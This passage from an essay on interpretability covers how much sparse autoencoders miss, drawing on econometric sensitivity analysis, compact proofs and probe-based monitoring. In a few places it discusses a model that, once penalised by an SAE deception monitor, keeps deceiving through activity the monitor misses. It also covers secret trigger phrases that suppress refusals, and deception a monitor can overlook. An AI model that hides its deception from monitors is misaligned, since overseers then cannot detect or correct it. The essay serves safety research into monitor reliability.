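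Shrinkage differs between latents, so a single correction for the whole SAE would not be enough. A researcher could refit the strengths of the active latents by least squares and test only what remains. Engels and colleagues ruled out uniform shrinkage as the main explanation for their results, but their check would not have detected every error in individual strengths.

Training does prevent some patterns in the remainder. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives conditions that an SAE must satisfy once small changes can no longer improve it. Under these conditions, a dictionary cannot learn concepts that are too similar to patterns it leaves in the remainder. But a missing concept can stay in the remainder if it varies widely while the dictionary's latents are inactive. The conditions apply to the training data, and the results on code show how they can fail on other data.

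Another problem is that the activation is both the SAE's input and its reconstruction target. Even in a correct regression, the residuals are correlated with the outcome y, because y includes them. For a least-squares line, regressing the residuals on y gives an R² of 1 minus the original R². In Anscombe's first set this is 0.33, although a straight line is the right model. Likewise, if an SAE reconstructed every concept perfectly and missed only noise in the activation, a regression on the activation would still predict some of the remainder.

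### Omitted variables

A remainder with no patterns can be misleading too, because a model can attribute the effect of something it omits to something it includes. Suppose hourly pay in dollars is

pay = 10 + 2 × schooling + 3 × skill

where schooling is in years, and skill equals 0.5 × schooling plus some variation v that is unrelated to schooling. An economist who has no data on skill will find that

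pay = 10 + 3.5 × schooling + 3v

The residual is 3v. It is uncorrelated with schooling and, if v has the same spread at every level of schooling, the regression passes the tests for uneven spread and wrong functional form. Yet the economist will conclude that another year of schooling raises pay by $3.50, when it raises pay by only $2 for someone whose skill stays the same. The documentation for PanelBox, a statistics package, also warns that RESET can miss an omitted variable whose effect is linear.

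If v were always zero, the regression would fit perfectly but the coefficient would still be wrong. The same can happen in an SAE. If all the French text in its training sample is about France, one latent can represent both the language and the country with no reconstruction error. The mistake would show up only on French text about somewhere else.

### A latent that stays silent

Absorption, the problem that Matryoshka training reduces, can happen even when the reconstruction is perfect. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proves this with two concepts, a general one, such as "starts with S", and a specific one that never occurs without it, such as "short". Their directions, f₁ and f₂, are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation is f₁ for most words that start with S and f₁ + f₂ for "short".

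The obvious solution is to have one latent for each direction. Chanin and colleagues compare it with this SAE:

| | Direction the encoder looks for | Direction the decoder adds |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | f₁ − f₂ | f₁ |
| Latent 2 | f₂ | f₁ + f₂ |

When the activation is f₁, latent 1 has strength (f₁ − f₂)·f₁ = 1 and latent 2 has strength 0, so the reconstruction is f₁. When the activation is f₁ + f₂, latent 1 has strength (f₁ − f₂)·(f₁ + f₂) = 1 − 1 = 0 and latent 2 has strength 1, so the reconstruction is f₁ + f₂. The remainder is zero in both cases, but latent 2 has absorbed the general concept, and latent 1 does not activate on "short" even though "short" starts with S.

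Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the general concept occurs alone on 20% of tokens and with the specific one on 5%. With one latent for each direction, the strengths add up to an average of 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 per token. With absorption, the average is 0.25. Many SAEs require decoder directions to have length 1, so latent 2 needs a strength of √2 and the average rises to 0.27, still below 0.30.

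Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with the same frequencies, and it learned the absorbing solution. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly.

"A is for Absorption" describes a real example in Gemma-2-2B. One latent was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with a probe for the first letter, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the letter. Deleting the "short" latent affected the model's spelling of the word, but no longer had much effect after the researchers removed the part of the latent's direction along the probe. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more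 common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

If the same thing happened to a latent for deception, a monitor that relied on it could miss specific kinds of deception. In the two-concept example, no test of the remainder could reveal the problem, because the remainder is always zero. Chanin and colleagues found the failures by comparing the latents with a probe trained on labelled words. This works for first letters because the right answer is easy to check, but labels for deception are much harder to obtain.

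### Similar scores, different dictionaries

Artificial data also let researchers compare explained variance with the number of concepts an SAE has found. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 concepts with random directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents to match the data. They counted a concept as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with some latent's direction.

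When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, but the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most common. When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 concepts even though it explained about 67% of the variance.

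TopK's near-perfect result shows that the task was possible, at least when every concept was equally common. On the more realistic data, all the SAEs left 29% of the variance unexplained. This is evidence against judging a dictionary by the size of its remainder, though it doesn't show that a bad dictionary can leave a small one. Korznikov and colleagues did not test whether patterns in the remainders would have distinguished TopK from the other designs.

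They also compared ordinary SAEs on real models with SAEs that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. On Gemma-2-2B, these baselines explained up to 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs. They also did nearly as well on tests of how easy latents are to describe (0.87 versus 0.90) and how well a few latents detect a given concept (0.69 versus 0.72). One baseline let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random start, so it could still do some real learning. The results therefore do not show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, but high scores on these tests are weak evidence that they have found the model's own concepts.

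### Explanations in words

Natural-language autoencoders, a newer method, replace the dictionary with ordinary language. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short English description, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports that Anthropic's versions for three Claude models explained about 60–80% of the variance. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the text is true.

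*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested how much an autoencoder's reconstruction score depends on the specific claims in its descriptions. The published autoencoder it examined, for Qwen-2.5-7B, scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto replaced claims in the descriptions with false alternatives, one at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The change made a detectable difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. Rewording the descriptions did little harm, but hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the general subject of the text and very little on its details.

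The 2% is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. The other 98% of claims may be true, but the reconstruction score would not have detected it if they were false. Separate probes recovered the general subject from the activations much more accurately than specific facts, which suggests that the activations did not contain many of the details in the descriptions.

In artificial stories and marketplace scenes where every fact was known, Dingeto found reconstructions that depended on false statements. If the verbalizer always writes "copper" when an object is silver, the reconstructor can learn that "copper" means silver and produce an accurate reconstruction from a wrong description. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. When Dingeto used a reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer, the share of these coded statements that affected the reconstruction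 fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements still affected it. Comparing the two reconstructors can therefore expose a private code that the original remainder would not reveal.

Editing the descriptions and observing the model can provide further evidence. Šekrst and Geld describe how Anthropic's researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Claude's planned rhyme, then used the difference between the two reconstructions to alter the activation. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This shows that the altered direction affects the rhyme, but a similar result for a claim such as "the model believes it is being tested" would be harder to interpret. The direction might represent that belief or some other feature that makes test prompts look artificial, and changing either could alter the model's behaviour.

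Dingeto proposes training the model itself so that simple probes can read chosen facts from its activations. In a small language model, these probes could still identify false claims after an adversary had edited the descriptions to keep the reconstruction score high. But researchers must choose the facts before training, and the probes don't show how the model uses those facts.

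## How far the unexplained part could overturn a finding

No test can show that the remainder contains nothing important, so a researcher can instead ask how strong something in it would have to be to reverse a particular conclusion, and then judge whether anything that strong is likely to be there. Economists have several ways to do this for variables missing from their data.

### Selection on what nobody recorded

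*Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables* (Altonji, Elder and Taber, 2005) studied whether Catholic high schools in the United States improve students' chances of graduating. Among students who attended a Catholic school in eighth grade, 98% of those who went on to a Catholic high school graduated, compared with 88% of those who went to a public one. The difference was still about 8 percentage points after controlling for family background and for earlier grades, test scores and behaviour. But families who choose a Catholic high school may also differ in ways the survey did not record, such as how much they help with homework.

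Altonji and colleagues measured how strongly the recorded influences on graduation were related to attending a Catholic high school. They then calculated how strongly the unrecorded influences would have to be related to attendance to explain the school's whole apparent effect. For graduation, that relationship would have to be 3.55 times as strong as the recorded one, which they thought highly unlikely. For going on to a four-year college, it would have to be only 1.43 times as strong. If the two relationships were equally strong, the effect on graduation would fall from 8 percentage points to 5, and the effect on college from 15 to 2 or 3. These lower estimates were too imprecise to rule out zero.

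The comparison makes sense only if the recorded influences resemble the unrecorded ones. Altonji and colleagues argued that because large surveys serve many purposes, their questions are more like a more or less random subset of everything relevant than a set chosen to remove bias from one study. They expected the unrecorded influences to matter less, if anything. Researchers include the controls they are most worried about, and anything that happens after eighth grade can affect graduation but not the earlier choice of school. This is why economists often treat 1 as the highest ratio they need to consider.

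### Adjusting the estimate

Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, turned this idea into a correction that uses two ordinary regressions, one with the control variables and one without. A simple approximation is

adjusted effect = controlled effect − δ × (uncontrolled effect − controlled effect) × (R_max − R_controlled) / (R_controlled − R_uncontrolled)

Each R is the R² of a regression. R_max is the R² the economist would get if the regression also included the missing variables. δ is the ratio of selection on unrecorded variables to selection on recorded ones.

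Suppose the estimated effect is 0.50 without controls and 0.40 with them, and adding them raises R² from 0.10 to 0.40. If δ = 1 and the full set of variables would explain all the variation (R_max = 1), the adjusted effect is 0.40 − 0.10 × 0.60/0.30 = 0.20. With δ = 2, it would be zero. If the full set would explain only 52% of the variation, the adjusted effect at δ = 1 is 0.40 − 0.10 × 0.12/0.30 = 0.36, and δ would have to reach 10 to reduce it to zero.

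The formula includes the changes in R² because poor controls alone can make an estimate look stable. Suppose instead that adding controls moves the effect from 0.50 to 0.49 and R² from 0.10 to 0.13. With δ = 1 and R_max = 1, the adjusted effect is 0.49 − 0.01 × 0.87/0.03 = 0.20, the same as before, even though many researchers would find such a small change in the estimate reassuring.

The choice of R_max, which nobody can observe, makes a large difference. In a 2016 version of the paper, Oster suggested 1.3 times the R² with controls (the source of the 0.52 above), because about 90% of results from randomised experiments would meet that standard. Only about 45% of a sample of non-randomised results from leading journals met it. Oster also tested the method on wage data constructed with a known true effect. The proposed range contained that effect in 89% of cases, compared with 62% for the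 usual confidence intervals.

### Criticism of the method

Oster warned against using the approximation as an estimate, because it needs conditions that rarely hold when there are several controls. The exact version requires solving a cubic equation, which can have three solutions. Economists usually report the δ at which the effect would be exactly zero. Masten and Poirier (2022) showed in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* that, because there can be multiple solutions, the effect can jump from positive to negative at a much smaller δ without passing through zero.

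One of Masten and Poirier's examples is a study which found that more people joined the Nazi party in German towns with more clubs and associations. A δ of 0.586 is already compatible with a negative effect of similar size to the original estimate, even though the effect would be exactly zero only if δ had a magnitude of 32. Masten and Poirier proved that the sign can always change at some δ of 1 or less, unless the researcher assumes a limit on how large the bias can be. The results are also unstable near δ = 1, the value that economists most often use. The original estimate was 0.17, but the possible values include −18.66 when δ = 0.99 and 15.64 when δ = 1.01. Researchers usually judge robustness by the δ that would make the effect exactly zero. In more than half of the published regressions that Masten and Poirier reanalysed, researchers would have had to know the sign already for that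 figure to be a valid guide to whether the sign could change.

*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) argues that people misunderstand what δ measures. It compares how strongly the missing and recorded variables are related to the supposed cause, after dividing each by the strength of its relationship to the outcome. A missing variable related ten times as strongly to both as the recorded variables are would therefore have a δ of 1, and so would one related a tenth as strongly. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier methods can be wrong about robustness when the controls are correlated with the missing variables, as they usually are.

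Cinelli and Hazlett proposed a different measure, the robustness value. It is the share of the remaining variation that a missing variable would have to explain, in both the supposed cause and the outcome, to reduce the estimated effect to zero:

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), with f = |t|/√df

Here t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and df is the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. One application is a survey in Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages had more favourable attitudes to peace. With t = 4.18 and df = 783, f is 0.149 and the robustness value is 13.9%. A missing variable that explained 7.6% of the remaining variation in both attitudes and who was injured would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. One that explained all the remaining variation in attitudes would need to explain only 2.2% of the remaining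 variation in who was injured to account for the whole estimated effect.

Whether 13.9% is reassuring depends on what else is known. The attackers had singled out women for sexual violence, so Cinelli and Hazlett argued that gender was probably the strongest influence on who was harmed within a village. A missing variable as strong as gender would explain about 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% in injuries, too little to eliminate the effect. They declined to set a general threshold because a value of 15% would mean little in a study whose researchers did not know why some people were exposed and others were not.

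### A latent that drives refusals

To apply these methods to an SAE, suppose a researcher thinks that a certain latent makes a model refuse harmful requests. In this invented example, the model's tendency to refuse across many prompts rises by 0.50 for each unit of the latent's strength, or by 0.40 after controlling for other latents. Adding those controls raises R² from 0.10 to 0.40. These are the same numbers as in the example above, so the true effect could be as low as 0.20 if the remainder is related to the latent and to refusals in the same way as the other latents are.

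Suppose also that the latent explains 5% of the variation in refusals that the other latents leave unexplained. Then f² = 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, and the robustness value is about 20%. To account for the whole effect, something in the remainder would have to explain about a fifth of the leftover variation in both the latent and the refusals. If none of the other latents explains close to that much, the researcher might reasonably keep the conclusion.

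Interpretability researchers have two advantages over economists here. They can record the remainder on every prompt and add it to the regression, whereas an economist has no data on a missing variable. But shrinkage leaves part of the latent in the remainder, so controlling for the remainder would hide some of the latent's real effect. Researchers can also delete the latent and see whether the model stops refusing. That is stronger evidence than any regression, but the latent's direction may include other concepts it has absorbed, and deleting it would remove those too.

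### When the unseen does not resemble the seen

The illustration's weak point is its assumption that the remainder resembles the latents. Altonji and colleagues could defend a similar assumption by arguing that nobody had designed their survey around one question, but an SAE's training selects what goes into the dictionary. It favours concepts that account for a lot of variance and, as in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, common ones. The remaining concepts are therefore likely to be rarer or denser than the latents, so the way the latents relate to refusals may tell us little about how those concepts relate to refusals.

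Like the average loss, all these measures can hide rare mechanisms. Suppose a secret phrase occurs in one prompt in 100,000 and, when it does, lowers the model's tendency to refuse by ten standard deviations. The phrase accounts for about 0.00001 × 10² = 0.1% of the variance in refusals. This is far below the robustness value of 20%, so the researcher would be right that the latent drives refusals on average. But the latent would not make the model refuse a request containing the phrase.

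The assumption would fail if training had rewarded concealment. Suppose a developer penalized a model during training whenever an SAE's latents showed signs of deception. The model might become more honest, or it might continue the same deception through activity the SAE does not capture. In the second case, the remainder would be much more strongly related to deception than the latents are. A δ of 1 would no longer be cautious, and there would be no obvious limit to replace it.

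### Assuming the worst

A researcher can calculate the most the remainder could change the output without assuming anything about what it contains. If changing an activation never changes the output by more than K times the length of the change, a remainder of length r can't change the output by more than K × r. K is called a Lipschitz constant.

The guarantee is valid but usually too weak to be useful. Suppose an activation has length 100 and the SAE leaves 20% of its squared length unexplained. The remainder's length is then √0.2 × 100, or about 45. If K = 2, the remainder could change the difference between the model's scores for refusing and complying by up to 2 × 45, or about 90. If the score for refusing is only 6 higher, the guarantee does not rule out that the remainder reverses the answer.

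The bound is loose because it assumes that the whole remainder points in the direction the model is most sensitive to. In a space with 4,000 dimensions, a random vector of length 45 typically has a component of only 45/√4,000 ≈ 0.7 in any given direction, which would change the difference by 1.4. Real remainders are not random and may change it by more than that, but probably by far less than 90. To guarantee the refusal, the researcher would need a remainder shorter than 3, or less than 0.09% of the squared length. A guarantee for all inputs would also require knowing the length of the longest remainder on any input, but researchers normally measure an average over a sample.

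Over several layers the bound grows quickly. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the rule, in which ε_ℓ is the largest possible error at layer ℓ:

ε_ℓ = K_ℓ × ε_(ℓ−1) + new error at layer ℓ

If every K is 2 and each of 18 layers adds an error of 1, the bound on the final error is 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143. Unrelated errors of the same size that no layer amplified would add up to only about √18 ≈ 4.2.

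Guarantees of this kind are more useful for very small changes to the input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined two attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had identified as detectors of repeated words. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, the first head attended to the expected word every time and the second did so on 36. For changes of size up to 0.0005, the method guaranteed this behaviour on all 60 prompts for the first head but on only one for the second. The guarantee therefore showed a much larger difference in reliability than ordinary inspection had. At a size of 0.002, the guarantee failed for both heads.

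### Compact proofs

An explanation of how a model works can tighten a worst-case bound by ruling out some of the ways errors could combine. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this to turn explanations into guarantees of accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

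In these models, the attention head attended about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number just below it, then copied what it attended to, so the largest number dominated the output. The rest of the model contributed negligibly.

Running such a model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs would prove how accurate it is. This requires no understanding of how the model works, but it would be impossible for a language model. A shorter proof uses the explanation to cover many inputs at once. It assumes the most harmful possible values for every part the explanation leaves out, so the unexplained part directly lowers the accuracy that the proof can guarantee. An ordinary ablation instead replaces the unexplained part with an average value, which may happen to be harmless.

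| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the model's main paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without allowing for errors that cancel | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify one path, with a careful bound on the error | 2 million | 63.3% |
| Same, with a cruder bound on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

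The third and fourth rows differ in whether the proof adds up the parts of the output before looking for the worst case. Suppose the output is the sum of two parts. For inputs of type A, the first part is −10 and the second is +10, and for type B the signs are reversed, so the sum is always zero. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets −20, which can never happen. If the researcher knows that both parts depend on the type of input, the proof can add them for each type first and get the correct worst case of zero.

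Guarantees were also higher for models that the explanation fitted better, even when the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations found by other methods. A more accurate explanation gives a higher guarantee, and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. An analyst cannot improve the grade by choosing a flattering measure of explained variance.

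### Noise without structure

The last row of the table is close to zero although the model and the explanation are the same as in the row above. Gross and colleagues had a similar problem with the attention head. Its preference for larger numbers comes from multiplying several matrices, and one pattern in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the product with this pattern alone causes little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless.

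They could confirm that the errors did not accumulate by multiplying the matrices, but they had no other explanation for why. They suspect that often no short explanation exists. If so, a proof has to be either very long or very weak, even if the unexplained part is harmless noise. This is a serious obstacle because it arose in models with only one layer, and large language models have dozens.

Writing a proof by hand for every model would be slow, so *Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to generate proofs from a crosscoder. The model was a small one trained on children's stories, and the errors for the full model were too large to guarantee anything. Much of the difficulty comes from neurons that respond to several latents at once, because the proof then has to cover how those latents interact. The researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions. When they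 kept only the strongest latent at each neuron of one layer, the penalised crosscoder retained 63% of the loss recovered by its full reconstruction, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. The penalty should make proofs easier, though a strong penalty also made the reconstruction worse.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, has proposed a standard that gives up certainty and treats errors as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In the 18-layer example, this would give an estimate of about 4.2 instead of a bound of 262,143. Gross and colleagues suggest the same approach as a possible way around unstructured noise.

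In 2024, ARC set out surprise accounting, its method for judging an explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. An explanation's total is the surprise of the facts it relies on plus the surprise of the model's behaviour given those facts, and a lower total is better.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to all of 1,000 questions, and that without an explanation either answer seems equally likely. The surprise is 1,000 bits. A researcher then finds an unusually large weight that pushes the model towards "yes". If finding such a weight by chance has a surprise of 30 bits, and the weight makes each "yes" 99% likely, the total surprise falls to 30 + 1,000 × 0.0145 = 44.5 bits. An explanation that covered only half of the questions would leave 500 bits of surprise for the other half. One that listed the model's answers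 would itself take 1,000 bits, so it would not reduce the total. Jorgenson and Griliches similarly thought it worthless to remove the productivity residual by definition.

This approach measures whatever remains unexplained in the same units as the complexity of the explanation. The result depends on what seemed likely beforehand, which would be hard to agree on for a large language model. An estimate that assumes the errors are unrelated can also be badly wrong if they are coordinated, as we would expect from a concealed mechanism.

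### Searching for missed components

Another check takes less computation and tests whether a search has missed anything important. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) included one with AtP*, a fast method for finding which components, such as attention heads and neurons, produce a behaviour. Like Marks and colleagues' method, AtP* relies on slopes and can miss components with thresholds. To look for missed components, a researcher can replace the activity of a random subset of those that seemed unimportant, measure the combined effect, and repeat with other subsets.

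Suppose 2,000 components seemed unimportant and each subset contains a random half of them. If one component actually has an effect of 1, the average effect will be about 1 higher for subsets that include it than for subsets that don't. With 400 subsets whose effects have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of this difference is 0.2, so the missed component should stand out even among 2,000. The same 400 runs test every component, whereas testing them one at a time would take 2,000. If nothing stands out, the researcher can put a statistical upper limit on the effect of any single component that the search missed.

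The limit assumes that components do not interact too much. If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, replacing only one of them may show no effect. The check also covers only the components on the researcher's list, so for a circuit made of SAE latents, the list would also need to include each layer's remainder. The check will miss a component that matters only after a secret phrase unless one of the test prompts contains that phrase.

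## Which safety claims a partial explanation can support

A researcher who has explained 80% of a model's activity can make some claims about its safety but not others. Finding a mechanism for deception in the explained part shows that the model has one, whatever the other 20% contains. Failing to find one shows much less, because it could be in the other 20%. The claims people make about models fall into five groups:

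| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Effect of a large remainder |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism is present | A probe or latent that tracks it, checked for coincidences in the data | Small |
| Changing it changes behaviour | A larger change in behaviour than random edits cause | Small, on the inputs tested |
| A monitor detects it at a given rate | Hits and false alarms on new, labelled inputs | Small if the monitor reads the whole activation, larger if it reads only an SAE |
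| A list of mechanisms is complete | The model behaves the same without everything else | Fatal, unless the remainder has no effect |
| A mechanism is absent | A search that usually finds similar mechanisms when someone plants them | Severe, because the mechanism could be there |

### Finding that something is present

*Decodability is Not Causality* tested Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on factual statements after instructing it to answer wrongly. One direction in the layer 20 activations still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. The sparse autoencoder for this layer had a reconstruction error of about 21%, but this doesn't affect the AUROC, because the scores come from the full activation rather than the reconstruction.

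*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a direction for harmful intent in each of 12 models, including some that no longer refuse harmful requests. A hundred labelled harmful prompts and a hundred labelled harmless ones were enough to find it.

Claims like these are more likely to fail because the researcher has misunderstood what the direction represents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found an SAE latent that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUROC of 0.82. The latent responded mainly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in the dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A smaller remainder would not have prevented a researcher from mistaking this latent for one that represents authorship.

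A probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a six-level scale and put a successful probe near the bottom. Claims near the top require a researcher to change the feature and measure what the model does.

### Changing behaviour

*Decodability is Not Causality* took this further step with the truth direction. The researchers removed either the whole direction or a set of 16 SAE latents from the activation, and counted how often the model's answer switched between "True" and "False":

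| Removed from the activation | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 latents aligned with the probe that also strongly influence the answer | 12.1% |
| The 16 latents most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random latents | 0.7% |

The researchers estimated each latent's influence from the slope of the model's answer, as Marks and colleagues did for circuits. The model always gave a valid answer, so the edits had not simply broken it. The size of the edit does not explain the differences either, because removing the 16 latents most aligned with the probe took away 13.9% of the activation's length on average, compared with 5.7% for the more effective set.

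These results hold despite the SAE's remainder. The researchers subtracted only the latents' contributions from the real activation, so the remainder was present before and after the edit.

In a sample of 800 statements, deleting the "truth latents" of a model told to lie changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The latents therefore push the model towards answering "True", and removing them did not make it more honest, though someone who knew only that the answers changed might have concluded that it did.

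A negative result would have been harder to interpret. If deleting a latent changes nothing, the model may not use it, or the remainder may contain enough of the same information to replace it. The remainder therefore matters more for claims that a mechanism has no effect than for claims that it has one.

### Monitoring at a measured rate

Researchers can measure how well a monitor works without knowing how the model works, provided they test it on labelled inputs that resemble those the monitor will receive and report the right metrics. A high AUROC, for example, can hide a low detection rate at a strict threshold. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* describes a deployed safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts when its threshold was strict enough to flag only 1% of harmless ones.

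Suppose a company receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. At that threshold, the classifier would catch 300 of the harmful requests and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 3% of the requests it flagged would be harmful. Readers couldn't tell this from a report that gave only the AUROC.

The remainder matters if the monitor reads SAE latents instead of the whole activation. In a March 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined whether SAEs help detect harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with different jailbreaks (text added to a prompt to get past a model's safeguards). Some of the harmless prompts were designed to look harmful, for example by asking the model only to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

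An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. Probes that combined about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected these probes to generalize better than the linear probe, because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs should have less opportunity to learn coincidences.

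To find out whether the SAE had lost the relevant information, Smith and colleagues trained another linear probe on its reconstructions. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, where the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from less than 0.1% to about 5%. They concluded that the SAE had discarded relevant information, which would then be in the remainder. This is probably right, but 0.048 is not an exact measure of the loss, because the probe may also have learned a less reliable direction from the reconstructions even if they still contained a better one.

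Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the drop to 0.039, so unsuitable training text explains only about a fifth of it. The sparse probes may also have failed for reasons other than the SAE's unexplained remainder. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not have a small set of latents for it. Smith and colleagues suspected several causes but could not separate them.

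### Simpler methods usually did better

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the same problem in 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players. They tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of other probes, then choosing the one that did best on a validation set, improved results. On average it did not, even when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. SAE probes beat the other methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

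The comparison also showed that the measured advantage of SAE probes depends heavily on which probes they are compared with. An earlier study at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this, the SAE probes outperformed the competing probes on 19.6% of the datasets they tried, but the competing probes still used only the last token. When they added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

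SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones when the test data differed from the training data. One latent recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. A monitor built on this latent would have had an excellent measured rate that applied only to English.

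Both are strong evidence against using current SAEs as monitors, though they are not fully independent, since Nanda co-authored both. They do not show that larger or better SAEs would fail. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary width made little difference but that SAEs with more active latents gave better probes, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that most published SAEs use too few.

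### Looking for the unexpected

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that tests like these use SAEs for the wrong purpose. An SAE calculates its reconstruction from the activation, so the reconstruction can't contain information that the activation lacks, and it usually contains less. Anyone who already knows which concept to detect, and has labelled examples, is therefore better off training a probe on the activation. Anyone who wants a model to mention a particular subject can ask it to, and in a comparison they cite, both prompting and further training worked better than strengthening an SAE latent.

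Peng and colleagues think SAEs are useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. An SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts, and a researcher can search it for those that, for example, predict which headlines attract readers or show what a model represents while it does addition.

The DeepMind study partly supports this. While inspecting latents, the team noticed that only the harmless prompts in their data included questions. They corrected this before training any probes, so the SAE helped the linear probe get a reliable score. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found a latent that often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and judged a quarter of the labels wrong. An ordinary probe also revealed these errors, so an SAE was not essential, though it is easier to find a problem by another method once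 you know it exists.

A large remainder does little harm when researchers use latents to suggest hypotheses. If a latent suggests that a model favours one political party, a researcher can test this by asking the model questions, however many other concepts the dictionary missed. But the successes show only that an SAE can find some unexpected things. They don't show how many it missed, which a safety researcher would need to know before declaring a model safe.

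### Claiming that a list is complete

A claim that an explanation is complete is much stronger. To support it, a researcher would have to remove everything the explanation leaves out and show that the behaviour remains on all the inputs the claim covers. Current explanations rarely come close to this. In Ameisen and colleagues' circuit diagrams, for example, 39% of the influence on the output came from error nodes.

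The truth experiment is a small-scale example. Removing the 16 most effective latents in the table changed 12.1% of the answers, about two thirds of the 18.1% changed by removing the whole direction. This supports the claim that these latents are important, but they can't be a complete list of what makes the direction work. The researchers found another list of 16 by also considering how strongly each latent was active, and removing those latents changed 17.6% of the answers. Both lists were short, easy to inspect and clearly better than random, and nothing in the first one indicated that a better one existed.

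The problem is larger for a whole model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Thirty million would be about 3% of a billion, and the share found may be lower still because the 30 million seems to include dead latents.

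Explained variance cannot replace a count of this kind, since most of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on artificial data explained much of the variance but found few of the concepts.

### Claiming that something is absent

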